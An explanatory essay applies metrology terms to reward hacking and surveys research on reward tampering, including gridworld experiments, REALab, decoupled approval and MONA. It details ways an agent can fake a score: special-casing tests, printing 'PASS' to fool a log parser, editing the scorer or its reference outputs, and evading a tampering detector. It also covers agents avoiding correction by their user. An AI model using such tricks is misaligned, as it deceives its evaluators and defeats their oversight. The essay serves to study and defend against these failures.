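# Tampering with the measuring instrument and gaming the measured quantity

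## What is measured, what measures it and what calibrates it

Reward hacking commonly means that an AI system gets a high score by means its makers did not intend. The usual example, which Laidlaw uses to open the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, is a boat in a racing video game steered by an AI agent (a program that chooses actions). The boat never finishes its laps and collects points by crashing into the wall repeatedly. The game's points counter worked correctly. In other cases the counter itself fails, because coding agents have edited the program that grades their code. People call both reward hacking, but fixing the first requires changing what earns points, while fixing the second requires preventing the agent from editing the grading program.

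Metrology, the science of measurement, keeps such faults apart as a matter of routine, since a laboratory that gets a strange number has to know whether to blame the sample or the instrument. AI evaluation has borrowed little of this. It "has little in the way of metrology", complains Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence (Extended Abstract)*, and its results are largely impossible to compare with one another. Metrologists have noticed the gap from their side. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) describe a workshop on AI in November 2025; one of its conclusions was that the two communities need a shared terminology. (JCGM is the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, through which eight international organisations agree on the field's terms.)

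### A bowl of flour on a kitchen scale

A cook puts a bowl of flour on a kitchen scale to find the mass of the flour. That mass is the measurand, which the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM), published by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML, 2012), defines as the "quantity intended to be measured". The mass of the flour and bowl together is a different quantity, and so is the volume of the flour. Any description of a measurand has limited detail, so some vagueness always remains, such as whether flour stuck to the spoon counts. The VIM calls this definitional uncertainty.

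The measuring system is everything that turns the flour's weight into a number: the tray, the sensor that bends under the load, the chip, the display and the battery. The number on the display is the indication, the vocabulary's term for the reading. An influence quantity doesn't affect the measurand but changes the relation between the indication and the result. For example, a hot kitchen can affect the sensor and change the number on the display even though the flour's weight is the same.

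Calibration has two steps. The cook first puts known weights on the scale and notes what it shows for each. The cook then uses that comparison to get from an indication to a result. If the scale shows 503 grams for a 500-gram weight, a reading of 503 means the bowl holds 500 grams. Calibration doesn't change the scale, unlike adjustment, which here would mean turning a screw until the display shows 500. OIML warns against confusing the two and notes that after an adjustment one usually has to calibrate again.

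The maker of the known weights compared them with better weights, somebody compared those with the standards of a national laboratory, and so on up to the definition of the kilogram. The VIM calls this sequence a traceability chain, though "calibration chain" is plainer. Uncertainty grows at every link. OIML adds that traceability does not ensure that a result is good enough for a given purpose, or that nobody made a mistake.

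### Why the measurand is the quantity "intended"

The vocabulary's first two editions defined the measurand without the word "intended". In 1984 it was the "quantity subjected to measurement", and the second edition of 1993 kept nearly the same words. The third edition added "intended", and its example of a voltmeter connected to a battery shows why. Suppose a battery would give 1.50 volts with nothing connected to it and has an internal resistance of 10 ohms, while the voltmeter has a resistance of only 140 ohms. The meter draws current, so some of the voltage drops inside the battery and the meter reads 1.50 × 140/150 = 1.40 volts.

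That reading is accurate in one sense, since 1.40 volts is the voltage across the terminals while the meter is attached. Under the old definition, that voltage is the measurand and the reading needs no correction. The new definition makes the measurand the voltage of the undisturbed battery. Attaching the meter lowers the voltage, so someone must multiply the reading by 150/140 to recover the 1.50 volts. The committee's note to the entry, JCGM's *VIM3 2.3 measurand*, explains that the point of the change is to separate the quantity people measured from the quantity they meant to measure, because they can then often calculate the second from the first.

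Mari, a member of the working group that maintains the vocabulary, adds in *Evolution of 30 years of the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM)* (2015) that the reference to intentions "has nothing to do with psychological issues". Mari argues that if a measurement report described whatever quantity the instrument happened to interact with, the number would depend on that instrument and be of little use to anybody else. The result is therefore attributed to the quantity that people defined beforehand, and the measurer does what they can to make the instrument interact with that quantity.

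In January 2026 JCGM decided to send the final draft of the fourth edition to its member organisations for a six-month vote. The draft of ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) gives the voting period as 21 April to 14 July 2026, and its catalogue entry lists it as not published. The draft has a new chapter on properties without order or size, such as colour, which uses "examination" instead of "measurement". A single pass or fail arguably belongs in that chapter, but counting passes is already measurement under the third edition, since OIML allows that measurement may consist of counting.

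### Quantities that exist only through a procedure

The battery has a voltage whether or not anybody measures it, but Rockwell hardness is defined by a conventional measuring procedure. A technician presses a diamond cone into a piece of steel with set forces and converts the depth of the dent into a number. OIML lists Rockwell hardness with other quantities defined by a conventional procedure, including the octane number of petrol, the Richter scale and a patient's pain on a scale from zero to five. One can rank such values, but the differences and ratios between them have no physical meaning, so a steel with a hardness of 40 is harder than one with a hardness of 20 but not twice as hard.

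Most AI benchmark scores, like Rockwell hardness values, mean little without the name of the test and the way of running it. The Rockwell procedure exists in writing, apart from any one machine, so a particular machine can fail to follow it and give a false reading. If the people who score an AI system write their procedure down, a scoring program can be wrong in the same way. If they instead define the score as whatever the program returns, no reading can ever be false, and an agent that overwrites the program to return 100 per cent has scored 100 per cent. Mari quotes the physicist Percy Bridgman for a similar view of length, that the concept involves "nothing more than the set of operations" by which people determine it.

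### From the scale to the scored agent

Many of the AI systems in question were trained by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, a program or a person grades the outcome with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm changes the agent's internal parameters to make highly rewarded actions more likely. This repeats many thousands of times. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, observed in late 2025 that developers increasingly train large language models this way on complex work such as software development. The model writes code, a program tests it, and the test result becomes the reward. The training algorithm receives only that number, so it reinforces the agent's actions equally whether ten points came from a working program or from a scorer that had been tampered with.

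Flour cannot respond to the scale in this way, which is the main caveat in borrowing the VIM's terms. Otherwise the terms carry over fairly well. Here is how they apply to a coding agent whose task is to write a function that sorts lists of numbers.

| Term | Kitchen scale | Coding agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose (not a VIM term) | A cake that rises | Software that sorts any list |
| Measurand | Mass of the flour | Share of ten listed tests that the function passes |
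| Measuring system | Tray, sensor, chip, display | The computer that runs the tests, the scoring code, the log of results |
| Indication, or reading | 500 g on the display | "10 of 10"; in training, the reward |
| Influence quantity | Heat in the sensor | Stray text in the log |
| Calibration | Comparison with known weights | Comparison of the scorer with reference outputs |
| Adjustment | Turning the screw | Changing the scoring code; retraining an AI scorer |
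| Calibration chain | Kitchen weight up to the kilogram | Reference outputs, a trusted sorting program, the definition of a sorted list |

When the scorer is an AI model, the examples and human labels it learned from calibrate it, as known weights calibrate a scale. There is no final standard, like the kilogram, to check those examples and labels against.

### Four ways to an undeserved ten

One can sort the ways to get an undeserved score by which part of this arrangement failed. The parts come from metrology and the cases from AI research, but neither field uses the resulting four classes as a set.

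Suppose the agent's honest attempt at the sorting function makes a single pass through the list and swaps any neighbours that are out of order. This sorts an empty list, a list of one number and a list of two, which are three of the ten tests. The function fails the other seven, whose lists are longer and more jumbled, so its true score is 3 of 10. The agent can raise the reading to 10 of 10 without learning to sort.

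It can add ten lines of code that recognise the ten test lists and return the right answer for each, which programmers call special-casing. The function now passes all ten tests, so the measurand has risen from 3 to 10 and the reading is correct. But the purpose is no better served, because the function is as useless as before on any other long list. This is gaming the measurand, as the boat did in the racing game.

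The agent can also leave the seven failures as they are and have its function print the word "PASS" each time it runs. The scorer logs everything that appears on the screen, and a parser (code that picks the results out of the text) counts the printed words as passed tests. The measurand is still 3. This is exploiting instrument error, because the agent has altered only its own product and an intact instrument has misread it.

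If the agent can write to the scorer's files, it can change the scoring code so that it always returns 10. This is tampering with the measuring system, which also includes changing the system's inputs or outputs. An agent that opens the log after the run and rewrites the lines has tampered, but one whose function prints misleading lines during the run has not. These cases are close, but the distinction is between the work that the agent hands in and everything that happens to that work afterwards.

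Finally, the agent can tamper with the calibration by overwriting the file of reference outputs with whatever its own function returns. The unchanged scorer then compares the two and counts ten matches.

A dishonest miller has the same choices. He can deliver full-weight sacks of stale flour, or set each sack on the corner of the tray where he knows the scale reads high. He can rest a thumb on the tray. Or he can file down the shop's check weights and wait for the shopkeeper to adjust the scale to match them. In the first two cases he touches only his own goods, and "proxy exploitation" is a convenient term for the two corresponding things an agent can do.

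### Four checks that tell them apart

The evaluator sees the same "10 of 10" in all of these cases. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to take further measurements, each replacing one more part of the setup.

The evaluator first measures again with an untouched copy of the scorer, kept where the agent could never reach it, and the old file of reference outputs. If the agent edited the scoring code, the reading falls to 3. Next, the evaluator recalibrates the copy from a higher standard by producing new reference outputs with a trusted sorting program. If the agent altered the old ones, the reading falls at this step. The evaluator then measures the same quantity by another method, calling the function directly and comparing the list it returns with the new reference outputs, while ignoring the log. The printed "PASS" lines can't affect this measurement, so if they were the trick, the reading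 falls to 3. If it is still 10, the function passes the tests, and the evaluator finally examines the purpose directly by running the function on a few hundred long lists that nobody wrote down in advance.

| What the agent did | Untouched copy | Copy, recalibrated | Another method | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edited the scorer | 3 | 3 | 3 | Fails |
| Altered the reference outputs | 10 | 3 | 3 | Fails |
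| Printed text that the parser misread | 10 | 10 | 3 | Fails |
| Special-cased the tests | 10 | 10 | 10 | Fails |

The last column has the same entry in every row. An evaluator who examines only the purpose learns that something is wrong but not where, so the order of the checks makes the diagnosis possible.

In OIML's vocabulary, two results are compatible when they differ by less than a chosen multiple of the uncertainty of their difference. If they differ by more, either a measurement was faulty or the quantity changed in between. The evaluator rules out a change in the quantity by freezing the agent's code before the first check. Counting ten tests adds almost no noise, but human judges and AI scorers score the same work differently from one day to the next, so only a large drop in their scores is meaningful.

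Measuring by another method tests selectivity, a system's ability to respond to one quantity without disturbance from others. OIML gives the example of measuring creatinine in blood without interference from glucose. The second method must not be disturbed by the same things as the first, or the two will agree and both be wrong. A second parser that also counts the word "PASS" would not help. A procedure-defined quantity leaves fewer options, because a quite different procedure measures a different quantity. The best available check is to carry out the written procedure again with independent equipment.

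The VIM defines verification as evidence that a thing meets specified requirements, and validation as verification where those requirements are also adequate for the intended use. The function with ten special cases passes verification but fails validation.

The checks can miss a combination of tricks because the table assumes an agent uses only one at a time. Suppose an agent special-cases the tests and also edits the scorer. The untouched copy then shows 10 because the function does pass the tests, and the edit does not change any reading. To find the edit, the evaluator has to compare the scorer's files with the originals.

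### The measurand is what the specification sets down

All of this rests on a convention: the measurand is the quantity that the evaluator wrote into the specification, here the share of ten listed tests. It is not the evaluator's hope of getting a good sorting function. To see what depends on this, write R for the reading, M for the measurand and P for how far the function serves its purpose, say the share of users' lists that it sorts. All three are numbers between 0 and 1, and

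R − P = (R − M) + (M − P).

R − M is measurement error. M − P is the amount by which the specification overstates the product's quality. For the single-pass function, P is close to 0 because users bring long lists. When the agent special-cases the tests, R and M are both 1, so there is no measurement error and the whole gap of 1 is between M and P. With any of the other three tricks, R is 1 and M is 0.3, so the measurement error is 0.7 and the gap between M and P is 0.3. The honest function also has a gap of 0.3 between M and P, because three of its tests were easy. Nobody cheated in that case, so a gap between M and P does not prove gaming on its own.

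If the measurand is instead taken to be the purpose itself, M equals P, the second bracket is zero, and the special-casing agent has produced a measurement error of 1. Gaming is then no longer a separate class, because the ten tests count as a bad part of the instrument and the agent has exploited their error.

The VIM's wording leaves room for this interpretation, since the evaluator surely "intended" to learn whether the function sorts. Mari's explanation counts against it, because in that explanation the result belongs to the quantity that somebody has defined. The better reason for the convention is that it helps an evaluator identify the right fix. A gap between M and P calls for a new specification, while a gap between R and M calls for repairing the instrument or guarding it better.

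A drawback of this convention is that identical code can be classified differently depending on how the evaluator words the specification. If the evaluator had specified the share of all lists of up to a thousand numbers that the function sorts, with ten tests to estimate it, the same ten special cases would count as exploiting instrument error.

NIST draws its line elsewhere. It counts a solution as cheating on an evaluation if it violates the evaluator's intent, whether or not the prompt explicitly prohibited the trick, and whether or not the model understood, or should have understood, that the trick was out of bounds. NIST treats a model's willingness to flout the spirit of its instructions as a separate and important issue. Its concern in evaluation is validity, because an unintended solution means that the test may not measure what people think it does. Such solutions also penalise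 the models that kept to the spirit of the task. By this standard all four tricks with the sorting function are cheating, so the standard is a good way to decide whether to throw out a score, but it does not show which part of the measurement setup to fix.

### Older names for the same things

The AI literature has several terms of its own for tampering with the measuring instrument and gaming the measured quantity, and researchers do not agree on the boundaries between these terms.

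The term "wireheading" comes from laboratory animals and science fiction characters with an electrode wired into the brain's pleasure centres. Writers on AI applied it to an agent that takes control of its own reward signal, but they never quite agreed on how broadly it applies. Some researchers have since replaced it with "reward tampering", which lets them specify what the agent tampers with: the function that computes the reward, the observations that go into it, or the preferences of the person who gives feedback. If a scorer learns from a person's feedback, tampering with that feedback is tampering with the scorer's calibration.

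Researchers who built formal models of tampering usually use "reward hacking" as the general term and divide it into two mutually exclusive kinds. Reward gaming is exploiting a flaw in the process that computes the reward, and reward tampering is modifying that process. This division follows the same boundary as the one around proxy exploitation. It puts special-casing and the misread "PASS" in the same class, although one produces a true reading and the other a false one.

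Other authors treat tampering as a kind of gaming, at the extreme end of a scale that begins with harmless shortcuts. The term "specification gaming" fits this view. Google DeepMind (2020) defines it as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome", and gives the examples of King Midas and of a student who copies a classmate's homework. Whether an agent that rewrites its scorer satisfies the literal specification depends on what the specification is. The agent satisfies "make this program return 10" but not "pass these ten tests", because the function still fails seven of them. In the comments on the essay *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, one reader discussed a case that seemed to fit both labels and doubted that the distinction was a natural one. Another replied that it might help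 to draw the causal chain and mark the point where the intervention happens. The four checks use measurements to do this.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of "reward hacking". It uses two reward functions, a true one and an imperfect proxy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true one. A proxy is unhackable if raising the expected return on it can never lower the expected true return. Replacing the single-pass sorting function with the special-cased one raises the proxy from 3 to 10 and leaves the true return near zero, so this pair does not show the proxy to be hackable. But suppose the special-cased function replaces an honest one that passes 9 of the tests and sorts nearly everything. The proxy then rises by one point while the true return falls to near zero, which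 shows that the proxy is hackable. The definition does not include the measuring instrument, so it does not distinguish a proxy that is high because the tests are narrow from one that is high because somebody edited the scorer.

NIST uses the term about as broadly. Its examples of cheating include a finding by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. METR's list ranges from modifying the tests or scoring code to obtaining the answers used to check the work.

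The term "reward hacking" is also ambiguous about when the cheating happens. In training, the score is the reward, so a trick that works becomes more likely. In an evaluation of a finished model, the checks give the sorting function the same four results, but the score is not used as a reward. People still call the same tricks reward hacking, often because they assume the model learned them in training. It may have, but a model can also learn to cheat from documents that describe cheating. Some authors therefore keep "reward hacking" for training and call the behaviour of the finished model "task gaming".

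## A gridworld agent that can fake diamonds or rewrite its reward

A gridworld is a board of square tiles on which an agent moves one tile at a time. Researchers like gridworlds because they can often work out the agent's best possible play exactly. They can also put the mechanism that computes the reward on the board, where the agent can reach it. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) developed their theory of tampering on such a board.

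The board holds diamonds, rocks and a goal area, and the agent pushes an object by walking into it. Its task is to bring diamonds to the goal area and keep rocks out. At every time step it receives

reward = (diamonds in the goal area) − (rocks in the goal area).

This difference is the quantity being measured. Everitt and colleagues made two variants of the board. In one, the agent can rewrite its reward function. In the other, it can fake the camera image that the reward function uses to count diamonds.

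### What honest work and tampering earn

To let the agent rewrite the formula, Everitt and colleagues gave it two adjustable weights:

reward = w₁ × (diamonds in the goal area) + w₂ × (rocks in the goal area).

The intended values are w₁ = +1 and w₂ = −1. Each weight has its own tile, and the agent flips the weight between +1 and −1 by stepping there. Another tile represents the user, and a visit to it sets both weights to their intended values. The weights start the wrong way round, so rocks earn points and diamonds lose them until the agent visits the user. With one diamond and two rocks on the board, these are the rewards per time step once the agent has finished pushing:

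| What the agent does | Reward it receives | Diamonds minus rocks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Visits the user, delivers the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Walks round the user, delivers both rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Sets both weights to +1, delivers everything | 3 | −1 |

An agent that maximises reward sets both weights to +1 and delivers everything, which scores lower under the intended formula than standing still.

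Walking round the user is an example of what Everitt and colleagues call feedback tampering, which means influencing how people train or update the reward function. Their other example is an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and writes itself a fake one that always gives maximum reward. Both are forms of tampering with the calibration, though the agent that avoids the user is an odd case because it keeps a badly set instrument from being corrected rather than corrupting it.

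DeepMind's *ai safety gridworlds*, a public collection of test environments, includes a version of this board that has no user and starts with correct weights. One layout is two tiles wide and four high, small enough to count every move. The top row is the goal area. The second row holds a diamond and a rock, the agent starts directly below the diamond, and the two weight tiles fill the bottom row. An episode lasts up to 100 steps, and an object in the goal area scores on every step after it arrives.

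An honest agent pushes the diamond up on its first move and collects 99 points. A tampering agent starts with the same push, walks down to the rock tile, flips the rock's weight as it steps off, and pushes the rock up on its sixth move. The rock then adds 94 points, bringing the total to 193. The original formula subtracts those 94 points, so the measurand is 99 − 94 = 5, which is what an untouched copy of the counter with both original weights would show. The agent loses no points by making the detour because the diamond keeps scoring during it.

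In the camera variant, the agent can't rewrite the reward function, which counts the diamonds visible in the goal area. The agent carries a camera that shows only the four tiles above and to the right of it. Each visit to a certain tile adds a fake diamond to the view, which Everitt and colleagues compare to taping a picture to part of the lens. The fakes move with the agent. If it tries to add a fifth, they all disappear.

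On this board, an honest agent delivers the one real diamond and earns 1 point per step. The tampering agent tapes four fake diamonds to the camera lens, walks to where the camera covers the goal area, and earns 4 points per step without delivering the real one.

### Tracing the paths from action to reward

One can count moves on a small board, but for larger problems Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which show what can affect what in a decision. A square stands for a choice the agent makes, a lozenge for a quantity it is trying to maximise, and a circle for anything else, such as the state of the board. A solid arrow from one thing to another means that the first may affect the second. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it chooses.

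On the ordinary board, the agent's action changes where the objects are, and their positions determine the reward:

action → board → reward.

The designer wants the agent to earn its reward along this path. Putting the weights on tiles adds a second one:

action → weights → reward.

With a camera, the reward depends on an observation, and the observation depends on both the board and the lens. There are again two paths:

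action → board → observation → reward

action → lens → observation → reward.

The drawing is for finding instrumental goals, which are events the agent has reason to cause because they lead to reward. Everitt and colleagues require that the agent can cause the event and that the event increases the reward the agent observes. Both conditions can hold only if the event lies on a chain of arrows from an action to a reward. Without such a chain, there is no incentive to cause the event, whatever the numbers are and however capable the agent is.

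A path in the diagram does not guarantee an incentive, because an arrow means only that one thing *may* depend on another. If the reward function already gives the maximum for every possible board, the agent gains nothing by changing the weights, even though the path through them is still in the diagram. Showing that an incentive exists requires specific numbers, like those in the table above.

A second rule is that if an event can affect the reward only through the agent's own later actions, the agent's only possible reason to influence that event is to learn more from it. A user's advice is such an event when it affects the reward only by helping the agent choose.

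A proof that an incentive is absent depends on the diagram including every relevant arrow. If the agent could persuade a technician to edit the weights and the designer didn't think of it, the diagram will lack that path and the proof won't apply to the real system. The diagrams also describe agents that maximise reward, and whether trained models do so is a separate question.

### Protecting the weights

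Jürgen Schmidhuber encountered this problem in 2007 while designing agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. He had the agent judge imagined futures by its current reward function. Suppose R(s; w) is the reward that weights w give to board s. A standard agent planning at time k adds up R(sₜ; wₜ) over the future steps t, so it can gain by changing the later weights. Schmidhuber's agent adds up R(sₜ; wₖ) instead. Later weights don't appear in this sum, so flipping a weight tile doesn't raise the sum directly. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function.

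Whether the agent visits the user also depends on whether its planning accounts for how a change in the reward weights would alter its later behaviour. If the weights change halfway through, the agent will start working towards something else and may undo its earlier work. On the board where the weights start out wrong, a version that accounts for this predicts that it would stop gathering rocks after visiting the user. It therefore avoids the user, leaves the weight tiles alone and gathers rocks, so its wrong reward function is never corrected.

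The other version plans as though it will always follow its current weights. It has no reason to avoid the user or flip the weights, and in the gridworld it ends up gathering diamonds as intended. The layout seems to help, because an agent that is indifferent to correction would not make a detour to get it, and here the user's tile is directly below the agent's start and a wall blocks the way to the right.

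These results depend on assumptions, which Everitt and colleagues identify from the arrows missing from their causal diagrams. The weights must be private, meaning they affect the world only through the agent's actions. This fails if, for example, other parties inspect the agent's reward function before deciding whether to cooperate with it. The reward for a board must also depend only on the board, not on what the weights have become by then. The version that plans for changes also assumes that the weights carry no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise, the agent might alter them just to learn from the user's reaction.

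Which version is better depends on whether the designer worries more about accidental changes to the reward function or about being unable to change it on purpose. Everitt and colleagues suggest that some standard learning algorithms may already fall on one side or the other, with variants of SARSA taking future changes into account and Q-learning ignoring them. (Both algorithms learn by trial and error how much reward each action leads to.)

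Another approach, uninfluenceable learning, lets the agent plan for corrections but not choose what they will teach it. One form, direct learning, treats the intended weights as fixed but unknown, and uses whatever the user provides as evidence about them. The agent can't change what the user intended, so it can gain only by getting better evidence. In the gridworld, if the agent knows that the user's update is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds.

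The agent never observes the intended reward, so it can't learn from experience how the user's statements relate to that reward. The designer has to specify the relation, and if the designer gets it wrong, the agent may dismiss a correct update as uninformative. Seeking better evidence can also cause harm. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user to learn more about their preferences.

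The counterfactual form avoids having to specify that relation. The agent predicts which weights the user would have set if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy, and maximises reward under those weights. In the gridworld, the harmless policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have rewarded diamonds, so it delivers the diamond. This requires that the agent has learned how the user makes updates, and that the same causes operate in the imagined case as in the real one. The prediction can take a lot of compute, and the agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made in the imagined case.

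Everitt and colleagues propose combining the approaches, so that the agent learns its objective in an uninfluenceable way but plans as though the learning process will never change. The agent then has no reason to stop the user from replacing a faulty learning process.

### Protecting what the reward function sees

These remedies don't help when the reward function is intact but the agent's observations are faked. One remedy for that is to give the reward function the whole history of actions and observations. In the gridworld, it could then give reward only if the agent has taken one step up, walked right and stopped, which solves the task without tampering. Such a function exists whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task. Everitt and colleagues call this approach "perhaps impractical", which seems an understatement, since anyone who can write down the correct moves could program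 the agent to make them. A more useful function would recognise success from the history without prescribing the route, but that is much harder to write.

Bill Hibbard proposed a more useful remedy in 2012, which was to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs. An agent that plans ahead needs a model of the world to predict what it will observe next. The reward function can use that model's estimate of where the diamonds are instead of the raw picture. Taping a fake diamond to the lens changes the picture, but a good model also includes how the fake got there.

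This works in the gridworld because the view starts clear and the agent can always clear it again by adding a fifth fake, so a model trained to predict future views has to remember where the real diamonds are. If the view could never be cleared, remembering them would help the model's predictions much less. In general, the observations must sometimes reveal whether the task is done, because a belief can't contain more information than the history it is based on.

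Changing weights cause a similar problem here. One model may encode 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor may encode the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads only the numbers would then reward the opposite behaviour. An agent that takes such changes into account may try to preserve its old model, while one that ignores them has no incentive to influence the model, provided the reward function is fixed and the model is private. If the reward function misinterprets some beliefs, the agent can still earn reward by adopting them, which exploits instrument error in a new instrument.

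Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019), in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, were less confident that basing reward on beliefs removes the problem. They sorted wireheading by which of six places the agent interferes with: the reward signal, the reward function, the observation, the process that produces observations, the belief, and the process that updates beliefs. An agent gains from tampering with observations only if its reward depends on them, so each time a designer bases the reward on something further inside the agent, the agent has a reason to tamper with two more things. A cleaning robot rewarded for believing that a room is tidy might find that belief in its memory and edit it.

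The disagreement stems from how the agent evaluates its plans. An agent that scores a plan by the reward the edited memory will produce will favor editing. If it instead evaluates the same plan with its present model, it predicts a dirty room and a changed memory, and gives the plan a low score. Everitt and colleagues' result covers only this second kind of agent.

Majha and colleagues demonstrated four of the six attacks in simulated gridworlds. In one, stepping on a blue tile replaced the reward with the largest integer that JavaScript handles safely, about 10¹⁶. Agents with limited planning didn't always find the tile, but agents that planned far enough ahead used it consistently. Majha and colleagues also conjectured that specification gaming is the only other kind of misalignment, so their scheme has no separate category for an instrument that misreads without being altered.

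All of these remedies protect a reward function that somebody still has to write, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. The remedies can keep the reading close to the measurand, but they don't bring the measurand closer to the purpose. If the owner of the board wanted the diamonds sold, each of these agents would still leave them in the goal area. Everitt and colleagues derived their results by reasoning about optimal agents, and left it to later work to test the designs on trained ones.

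### A reward stored in two blocks

Colleagues at DeepMind had already begun such tests. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world in which the reward reaches the agent only through physical objects. Two blocks stand on the floor, and the agent receives the distance between them along one axis as its reward. At each step a program moves one block to show the correct value, but the agent can push or carry either block. Moving the block that the program adjusts falsifies one reading, while moving the other falsifies every reading from then on.

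The simulation records both the value the program wrote and the value the agent read, so the experimenters can calculate the measurement error directly. But Kumar and colleagues write that they have no principled way to distinguish whether an agent caused the error by actively tampering or by merely failing to keep the blocks in working order. They recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

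Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) tested neural network agents for tampering in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. The agents had to collect small apples worth 1 point each, then unlock a door to reach a large apple worth 10, which ended the episode. An episode counted as tampering if the written and observed values differed by more than 10 at any point. The baseline agent trained on the true reward, which did not pass through the blocks.

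| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Baseline without the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent mostly ignored the apples and moved the blocks. The detector was a neural network trained on examples of tampering. When tested on a standard agent it had not seen, it caught every episode with tampering. But an agent then trained against the detector learned to turn back and forth between the two blocks, nudging each a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46 per cent of episodes. The baseline agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks but still disturbed them in 6 per cent of episodes, so that rate is not evidence of an incentive to tamper.

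In the approval method, a supervisor scores each action for its long-term value and the agent maximises only the next score, so it has no reason to set up future opportunities for tampering. The agent still threw the blocks around when its route to the apples happened to pass them.

Decoupling also removes that incentive by separating the action the agent takes from the action the supervisor scores. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It takes one and requests a score for the other, and the training algorithm updates the policy using only the scored action.

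An example from the paper's appendix shows why decoupling helps. The agent can do the desired action, which deserves a score of 1, or a corrupting action, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score appears. Under ordinary approval training, the corrupting action receives 0 + 10 and beats the desired action's 1. With decoupling, if the agent carries out the corrupting action with probability p, a question about the desired action brings an average score of 1 + 10p, and a question about the corrupting action brings 0 + 10p. Corruption raises both averages equally, so the desired action is always ahead by 1.

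Uesato and colleagues proved this for any tampering that adds the same amount to every score in a given situation. Under such tampering, the average training update for the policy-gradient method in the table, which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, is the same as it would be without tampering. A Q-learning version needed an extra correction, and even with it the agent tampered in 12 per cent of episodes, compared with 26 per cent without decoupling.

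Uesato and colleagues say that this assumption is too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise scores only when the supervisor is asked about those same actions. For example, an assistant might persuade its user that persuasion is good. The experiments also used an ideal supervisor, a neural network that had learned the task from the true rewards. A human supervisor would make mistakes and have to judge actions that nobody carried out.

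*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) revives the idea of rewarding only the next step. The agent maximises its immediate reward plus an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this forecast without seeing how things turn out. Farquhar and colleagues used a causal influence diagram to prove that this agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent may have an incentive to control all of them.

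One test of MONA is a gridworld in which the agent is supposed to deliver one block but can push another in front of a camera and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced it on a 4×4 board. With an ideal overseer, the ordinary agent blocked the camera and cheated at a rate of 91.5 per cent, while the agent trained with MONA did so at a rate of 0.0 per cent. The more the overseer's approval depends on results, the closer MONA comes to ordinary reinforcement learning, and the cheating can return.

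MONA doesn't address tricks that take a single step, so the agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action. MONA also prevents the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. Partly for that reason, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025 and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

### Where the instrument ends

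The theory behind these remedies depends on a distinction between the reward function and the rest of the world, but the rules of a gridworld don't make one. The same rules could describe a game in which the weight tiles are bonus squares and flipping them is good play. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this. They define tampering with the reward function as breaking the conditions under which the user assumes the function will work, such as the condition that the agent doesn't walk around the user.

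Their definition for the camera is similar. The agent tampers if it changes the relation between the relevant facts and the observation "beyond its intended range of variation". The definition needs such a range because the agent changes what the camera shows of a diamond whenever it turns its head, which nobody would call tampering. The designer sets the range, so two designers could set different ranges for the same camera. If nobody has set one, the definition can't be used to decide whether the agent has tampered.

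The taped picture is an easy case of tampering because the agent has altered the lens. A clean camera in the same place would show an empty goal area.

Suppose instead that the agent holds the picture in front of the lens. The camera still works and shows what is in front of it, so the relation between the whole state of the world and the image has not changed. Everitt and colleagues still want to count this as tampering, so they define the relation in terms of the facts that matter for the task, here the positions of the diamonds. An untouched camera would show the same fake diamonds if it were placed beside the old one, but not if it were placed between the picture and the goal area. The result of measuring with an untouched copy therefore depends on whether the space between the lens and the goal area is part of the measuring system.

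If the measured quantity is the number of diamonds in the goal area, the space between that area and the camera can reasonably be treated as part of the instrument, because light has to cross it for the diamonds to be counted. An agent that puts a picture in that space has altered the instrument's input, which is tampering. If the measured quantity were the number of diamonds visible from the camera's position, the picture would be part of the scene, and the agent would be gaming the measured quantity. The block in front of the camera in the MONA gridworld could likewise be tampering or gaming, depending on how the measured quantity is specified.

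The extreme case is the delusion box, which Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described in 2011. The agent builds a box around itself and its reward function and controls everything that enters. The reward function is undamaged, but it receives nothing from the outside world. An agent that relies on the same observations as its reward function has some reason not to build the box, because doing so would blind it. Giving the reward function its own camera removes that reason, even though it sounds like a safety measure.

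The hardest case to classify is a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, appears to be at its destination without having gone there, and stops driving. Everitt and colleagues list it as an example of tampering, although the car has not altered the design of the receiver or obstructed it. Under the classification used for the sorting function, it looks like exploiting instrument error.

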